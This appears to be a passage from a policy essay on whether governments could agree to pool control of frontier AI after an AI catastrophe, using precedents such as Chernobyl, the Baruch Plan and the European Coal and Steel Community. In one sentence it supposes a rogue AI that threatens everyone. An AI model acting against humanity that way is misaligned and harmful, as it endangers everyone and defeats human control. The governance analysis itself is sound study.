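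The last column uses unrounded figures. A worse catastrophe leaves less time in this example because will is capped at 1. The extra fear prolongs will by 1.8 months, but the extra damage delays recovery by 2.9 months.

Also, 3.7 months is a short time in which to set up any institution. Governments could gain time by starting to negotiate before they can carry out inspections. They could then sign an agreement while people still cared and build the inspectorate afterwards, although a signed agreement can lose its funding when attention moves elsewhere.

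### How long attention lasts

*Focusing attention, defocusing policy* (Galanis, Ricchiuti and Tippet, 2026) models a similar conflict in climate policy, where a disaster makes voters want action on climate change but destroys some of the money needed for it. In a simplified version of the model, the effect on policy after *t* periods is *a*λ_H^*t* − *b*λ_K^*t*, where *a* is the initial push from public concern, *b* is the initial drag from lost resources, and λ_H and λ_K are the shares of these effects that remain from one period to the next.

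If concern starts stronger than the drag on policy but fades faster, policy first rises above its normal level and later drops below it. It crosses the normal level after ln(*a*/*b*)/ln(λ_K/λ_H) months, where *a* and *b* are the starting strengths of concern and drag, and λ_H and λ_K are the fractions of each that remain from one month to the next. If concern starts 20% stronger and halves every 12 months, while the drag halves every 18, policy falls below normal after about nine and a half months.

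In the climate model, the best time to act is straight after the disaster, because lost resources make policy more expensive but never impossible. In the invented example, governments have to wait. A government that is still above the minimum capacity should therefore act at once, because its position may only get worse, while one that has fallen below it has to rebuild its capacity first.

Galanis and colleagues also find a reason why the worst disasters may produce less policy. To a first approximation, doubling the severity doubles both the demand for action and the strain on resources. More precisely, the strain tends to grow faster than severity, because a government that has already lost a lot can less easily spare the next dollar. Extra fear adds less and less to demand, because voters who already expect another disaster see little value in making it slightly less likely. This comparison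 leaves out some of the ways governments would adjust their plans, so it shows only what could happen.

Galanis and colleagues use a real case, a series of eight storms that hit Western Europe in 1990, as an illustration and not a test. Finland, the Netherlands, Luxembourg and Denmark had an exceptional number of climate-related disasters that year by their own standards. Over the next decade they passed fewer laws to limit climate change than 12 other Western European countries, even though concern about global warming tended to rise more where the storms had done more damage.

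This is a weak example of lost capacity, because the storms cost the four countries roughly 3% of GDP and left their governments fully able to legislate. A count of laws is also a poor measure of their strength. Finland, the Netherlands and Denmark, for example, were among the first countries to tax carbon, between 1990 and 1992. The wider research that Galanis and colleagues review is more persuasive. Disasters often raise concern about the climate, but one study of European political parties found that only the Greens paid more attention to the environment after extreme weather, and only briefly. Another study, covering 85 countries, found no general link between the frequency or severity of hazards and better policies for reducing disaster risk.

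There are few direct measurements of how long support for reform lasts. One comes from Gallup's polls on American gun laws. The share of respondents who wanted stricter laws was 43% in October 2011. It was 58% in December 2012, just after a gunman killed 26 people at Sandy Hook Elementary School, and 49% the following October. If the increase shrank by the same proportion each month, it halved about every seven and a half months. The rise in Americans' trust in their government after 11 September 2001 halved in roughly six months. At either rate, political will in the invented example would run out at about the time capacity became sufficient, or before.

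People who suffer the damage themselves may remember it longer. The economist Justin Gallagher found in 2014 that Americans bought more flood insurance in the year after a flood, and that purchases took most of a decade to fall back to their earlier level. Memories of a catastrophe that affected most households might fade as slowly. But buying insurance is a private decision, and voters can stop supporting a treaty while they are still afraid.

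### From shock to treaty

International agreements have often taken longer than public attention lasts.

| Shock | Agreement | Months from shock to adoption |
|---|---|---|
| Sinking of the *Titanic*, April 1912 | Convention on safety at sea, January 1914 | 21 |
| Cuban Missile Crisis, October 1962 | Partial nuclear test ban, August 1963 | 10 |
| Discovery of the ozone hole, May 1985 | Montreal Protocol, September 1987 | 28 |
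| Chernobyl, April 1986 | Two nuclear accident conventions, September 1986 | 5 |
| SARS, March 2003 | Revised International Health Regulations, May 2005 | 26 |
| COVID-19, March 2020 | Pandemic agreement, May 2025 | 62 |

Only the missile crisis and Chernobyl produced agreements within the 10.2 months of the invented example. The other four show that officials can keep working after the public has lost interest. But the table includes only shocks that led to an agreement. The Three Mile Island nuclear accident of 1979 led to none, and the Fukushima accident of 2011 led to a nonbinding action plan.

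The two fastest agreements built on earlier work. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had been discussing a test ban on and off since 1958. The IAEA says it published guidelines in 1984 on helping each other after a nuclear accident, so governments had something to work from in 1986.

The response to the Chernobyl disaster shows how fast a working institution can act. The reactor exploded on 26 April 1986. On 21 May the IAEA's board decided to call a meeting of government experts, according to the IAEA's *Measures to Strengthen International Co-operation in Nuclear Safety and Radiological Protection* (1986). Experts from 62 countries, including the United States, the Soviet Union and China, met in Vienna from 21 July to 15 August and agreed by consensus on two conventions, one on notifying other countries of nuclear accidents and one on providing assistance. Governments adopted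 them on 26 September. The notification convention needed the consent of only three states and took effect a month later, while the assistance convention took effect in February 1987, according to the IAEA.

The conventions also required very little of the states that joined. A government must tell its neighbours at once about an accident that could spread radiation across a border, and must keep a contact point open at all hours. Each government decides for itself whether it can help another country that asks. Any party can leave the notification convention at a year's notice, and neither convention gives inspectors access to reactors. Chernobyl also had not damaged the Soviet foreign ministry or the IAEA. Five months is therefore a reasonable estimate of how soon governments with their capacity intact could agree to warn each other about AI incidents, but a very optimistic one for an agreement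 on pooling.

A second, larger shock can also undo the response to the first. The 1914 convention on safety at sea was due to take effect in 1915, but by then most of the countries that signed it were at war.

### The United Nations and the states with capacity to spare

The founders of the United Nations avoided the problem of timing by starting early. From 1942 to 1945, American diplomats studied why the League of Nations had failed and drafted a replacement, as Haynes and Ignatieff describe. They had a draft charter by August 1943, two years before the war ended, according to the Jewish Virtual Library's *United Nations*. The proposals that the United States, Britain, the Soviet Union and China issued in October 1944 were largely based on that draft.

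The United Nations was founded before political will had much time to fade. The US Senate approved its charter by 89 votes to 2 on 28 July 1945, a month after the signing, and the organisation came into existence on 24 October, after 29 countries had ratified, according to *How was the United Nations formed after World War Two*.

The damage was also uneven. The Soviet Union had lost around 27 million people and China well over 10 million, while the American mainland was almost untouched and the US economy had grown by more than half during the war. The State Department could spare teams of diplomats to plan a future organisation while other governments were fighting on their own soil. The more damaged states mainly had to read the drafts, argue over them and decide. This is a good reason to doubt that a catastrophe must leave every government unable to act. If one government still has its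 lawyers and engineers, they can draft the texts for the others.

The governments still able to act after an AI catastrophe might not be the ones whose action is most needed. If the United States and China were both badly hit, European governments could draft an agreement and lend inspectors, but they hold few of the world's AI chips and could not bind either country to the agreement.

If only one of the two countries was hit, the other might not be frightened enough to act. In the invented example, suppose the damaged country's will starts at 0.9 and its capacity recovers after 6.5 months. The undamaged country keeps full capacity, but its will starts at 0.6 and halves every 12 months. After 3.2 months its will falls below 0.5 and it no longer wants to act, more than three months before the damaged country is able to. Uneven damage helps most when countries that escaped the harm are frightened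 too.

The UN is also a limited precedent for pooling, because its charter gave the five strongest members a veto over Security Council decisions and left them in command of their own armies.

### The European Coal and Steel Community

Six European countries went further. On 9 May 1950, five years after the war in Europe ended, the French foreign minister, Robert Schuman, proposed that France and West Germany place their coal and steel industries under a common authority. The two countries signed a treaty with Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg in April 1951, and it took effect in July 1952. The treaty created a High Authority that could tax coal and steel producers, fine them and make decisions that bound the member states. Countries needed coal and steel both to wage war and to rebuild, so this is one of the closest precedents for pooling frontier AI.

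The six did this after much of their recovery was over. By 1950 Western Europe's industrial output had passed its pre-war level. The United States also sent about $13 billion in Marshall Plan aid between 1948 and 1952. The historian Alan Milward argued that recovery was under way before the aid arrived, and that the aid mattered less than Americans tended to think. Either way, nobody asked the governments of 1945 to run a shared industrial authority while their railways were bombed and their cities hungry.

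The six countries pooled control seven years after the fighting stopped, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that political will always fades first. Under the invented example's assumptions, hardly any would have remained by then. Memories of two wars mattered, but governments also had current reasons to support the plan. France needed coal from Germany's Ruhr region for its steelworks. West Germany wanted to escape the remaining Allied limits on its steel production. The United States wanted a stronger Western Europe to resist the Soviet Union. Interests like these can last long after the shock has passed. A plan for pooling AI might therefore survive a slow recovery if it offered each side something it wanted anyway, such as access to chips or medical models.

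Two other decisions show how narrow the success was. Britain, which had suffered less than its continental neighbours and had never been occupied, declined to join. The same six countries signed a treaty to create a common army in May 1952, but France's parliament rejected it in August 1954. The six had enough capacity for both projects, but France was not willing to pool its army with a recent enemy's.

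### The Baruch Plan

In 1946 the United States had the only atomic bombs, the scientists who had built them, and a public that widely expected the next major war to destroy cities. The attempt to put atomic weapons under international control still failed. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) examines this period for lessons about technologies such as AI. It finds that radical plans for international control can win broad support in such conditions, but that the support may be weak and short-lived.

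Under the first detailed plan, which a committee finished in March 1946, a UN authority would own the world's uranium and run every plant with a military use. It would spread its facilities among several countries so that none would gain too large an advantage if the arrangement collapsed. Bernard Baruch, the financier who presented the American proposal in June, made the plan tougher. He wanted swift punishment for violators, with no veto to protect them, and a survey of Soviet resources as the first step. The United States would give up its bombs only at the end, so it could have learned where the Soviet uranium was and then withdrawn.

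Moscow proposed the reverse order, in which countries would first destroy their atomic weapons, within three months, and the Soviet Union would keep its veto. On 30 December 1946 the UN's Atomic Energy Commission approved a report based on Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The Soviet Union could still block the plan in the Security Council, and governments never adopted it, as the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* explains.

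In August 1945 Stalin ordered a crash programme to build a bomb. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, he did not appear to fear either the weapon's effects or an arms race. Fear was much stronger on the American side, and the case can be read as one where the Soviet government, the more reluctant of the two, had not become willing. But American support for international control was shallow too. In polls from September 1945, about 70% of Americans did not want to share the secret of the bomb, although 90% thought the country could not keep it for long. Many officials expected the monopoly to last for years. By the middle of 1946, less than a year after Hiroshima, the Truman administration had given up what little hope it had of an agreement and was negotiating for propaganda purposes.

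The Soviet atomic programme is also evidence that a badly damaged government can find people, money and electricity for the project it cares about most. The Soviet Union was among the countries the war had damaged most, yet it tested a bomb in August 1949. One historian whom Zaidi and Dafoe cite estimates that the programme cost more than the American one. If a government rebuilding its own AI laboratories after an AI catastrophe said that it could not spare the staff to host inspectors, its rival would have good reason to treat that as a refusal.

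Zaidi and Dafoe think better policymaking would probably not have saved the plan. Any inspection thorough enough to reassure American leaders would have looked to Soviet leaders like a threat to their state's survival. Zaidi and Dafoe suggest a deal might have been easier if the two sides had been equal in both nuclear and conventional forces, because they could then have made matching concessions. Uneven losses of compute would make an AI deal harder and bring back the staging problem of 1946, because the side that was behind would have to reveal its remaining chips before the side that was ahead gave anything up.

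The plan is a single case, and Zaidi and Dafoe list ways in which AI differs from the bomb. Private companies build AI, many countries already use it, and inspectors would find it harder to track than uranium. Most of the differences make control harder, but they also note that today's great powers know more about each other than those of 1946 did, which makes control easier. The case shows that fear and a functioning state are not enough to bring about pooling, though it does not show that pooling is impossible.

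### Whether war makes states stronger

One body of research suggests that severe harm need not weaken governments. The sociologist Charles Tilly summed up his view in 1975 with the phrase "War made the state, and the state made war." To pay for armies, European rulers had to count their subjects, tax them and hire officials to do both, and the officials stayed when the wars ended. Rulers who failed to build this administration tended to lose their territory to those who had.

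The economists Timothy Besley and Torsten Persson modelled this formally in 2009. In their model, a government decides how much to invest in its ability to raise taxes and enforce contracts, and the investment yields results only in later years. It invests more when it expects to need money for something that benefits everyone, such as defence against a foreign enemy. They found that countries with more past wars against other states had greater capacity to tax. In later work they argued that civil war has the opposite effect, because each side fears that its opponents will inherit whatever it builds.

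If they are right, the kind of conflict an AI catastrophe caused would matter as much as the damage. A rogue AI that threatened everyone might have the same effect as a foreign enemy, leading citizens to accept new taxes and agencies. A catastrophe that set citizens against each other, or against their own government for having funded the developer, would be closer to a civil war.

The Second World War shows that a government's capacity can grow quickly. About 4 million Americans paid federal income tax in 1939 and more than 40 million in 1945, and in 1943 employers began deducting the tax from wages, as they still do. But this happened in the country that the fighting had damaged least.

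Critics doubt that war generally strengthens states. The sociologist Miguel Centeno found that wars in Latin America mostly left governments in debt without stronger administrations, because rulers borrowed abroad and taxed trade at the ports. Nicola Gennaioli and Hans-Joachim Voth argued in 2015 that war strengthened European states only after gunpowder made armies expensive and winning came to depend on money. Even then, it helped states that were already fairly unified, while divided ones fell further behind.

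Survivorship bias is another problem. By Tilly's count, Europe had about 500 more or less independent political units in 1500 and about 25 in 1900. A study of only those 25 will find that war was associated with strong government, but it will leave out the hundreds of units that disappeared.

The main difficulty for a joint body is the time scale. Most of this research covers decades or centuries, and much of it concerns preparing for war, which can strengthen a state without destroying anything. It gives some reason to expect that governments would be more capable ten or twenty years after an AI catastrophe than before it, but little reason to expect this in the first year, when political will would be strongest. The added capacity would also be national, and a government could use it for a joint body or, as Stalin did, for its own programme.

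### Control by the least damaged power

Uneven damage could also let the strongest surviving state control everyone else's AI. This could happen sooner than pooling, because it needs capacity in only one country. In the invented example, the damaged government needs 6.5 months before it can help build a joint body, and an undamaged rival could use that time to set the rules alone.

Such control might stop dangerous development, but it would not be pooling, since the strongest state would give up nothing. In November 1945, American troops broke up Japan's cyclotrons, machines used in nuclear physics research, and dumped parts in Tokyo Bay. Japan's government had no say, and American laboratories continued their own work.

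Cases are harder to classify when the stronger state creates an international organisation and dominates it. Zaidi and Dafoe report that a Soviet physicist who advised his country's delegation in 1946 expected any international atomic authority to be American in practice. Three questions would help to determine whether such a body is a form of imposed control. Does it inspect the strongest member's data centres on the same terms as the others'? Can it make a decision that this member opposes? Could a weaker state have refused to join without facing attack or the loss of food and fuel? If the answer to all three is no, the body is a form of imposed control, regardless of how its charter describes it.

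Imposed control can become shared control. In 1949 the United States, Britain, France and the Benelux countries set up an International Authority for the Ruhr, which decided how much of the region's coal and steel West Germany had to export. The Germans resented it. Three years later the Coal and Steel Community replaced it with rules that applied equally to French and German mines. West Germany accepted them partly because the alternative was continued Allied control.

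China or the United States would be much harder to coerce than occupied Germany or Japan. China and the United States both have nuclear weapons on submarines, which could survive a catastrophe that ruined ministries and power grids on land. A government too badly damaged to staff an inspection agency might still be able to destroy its rival's cities, so the rival would need its consent.
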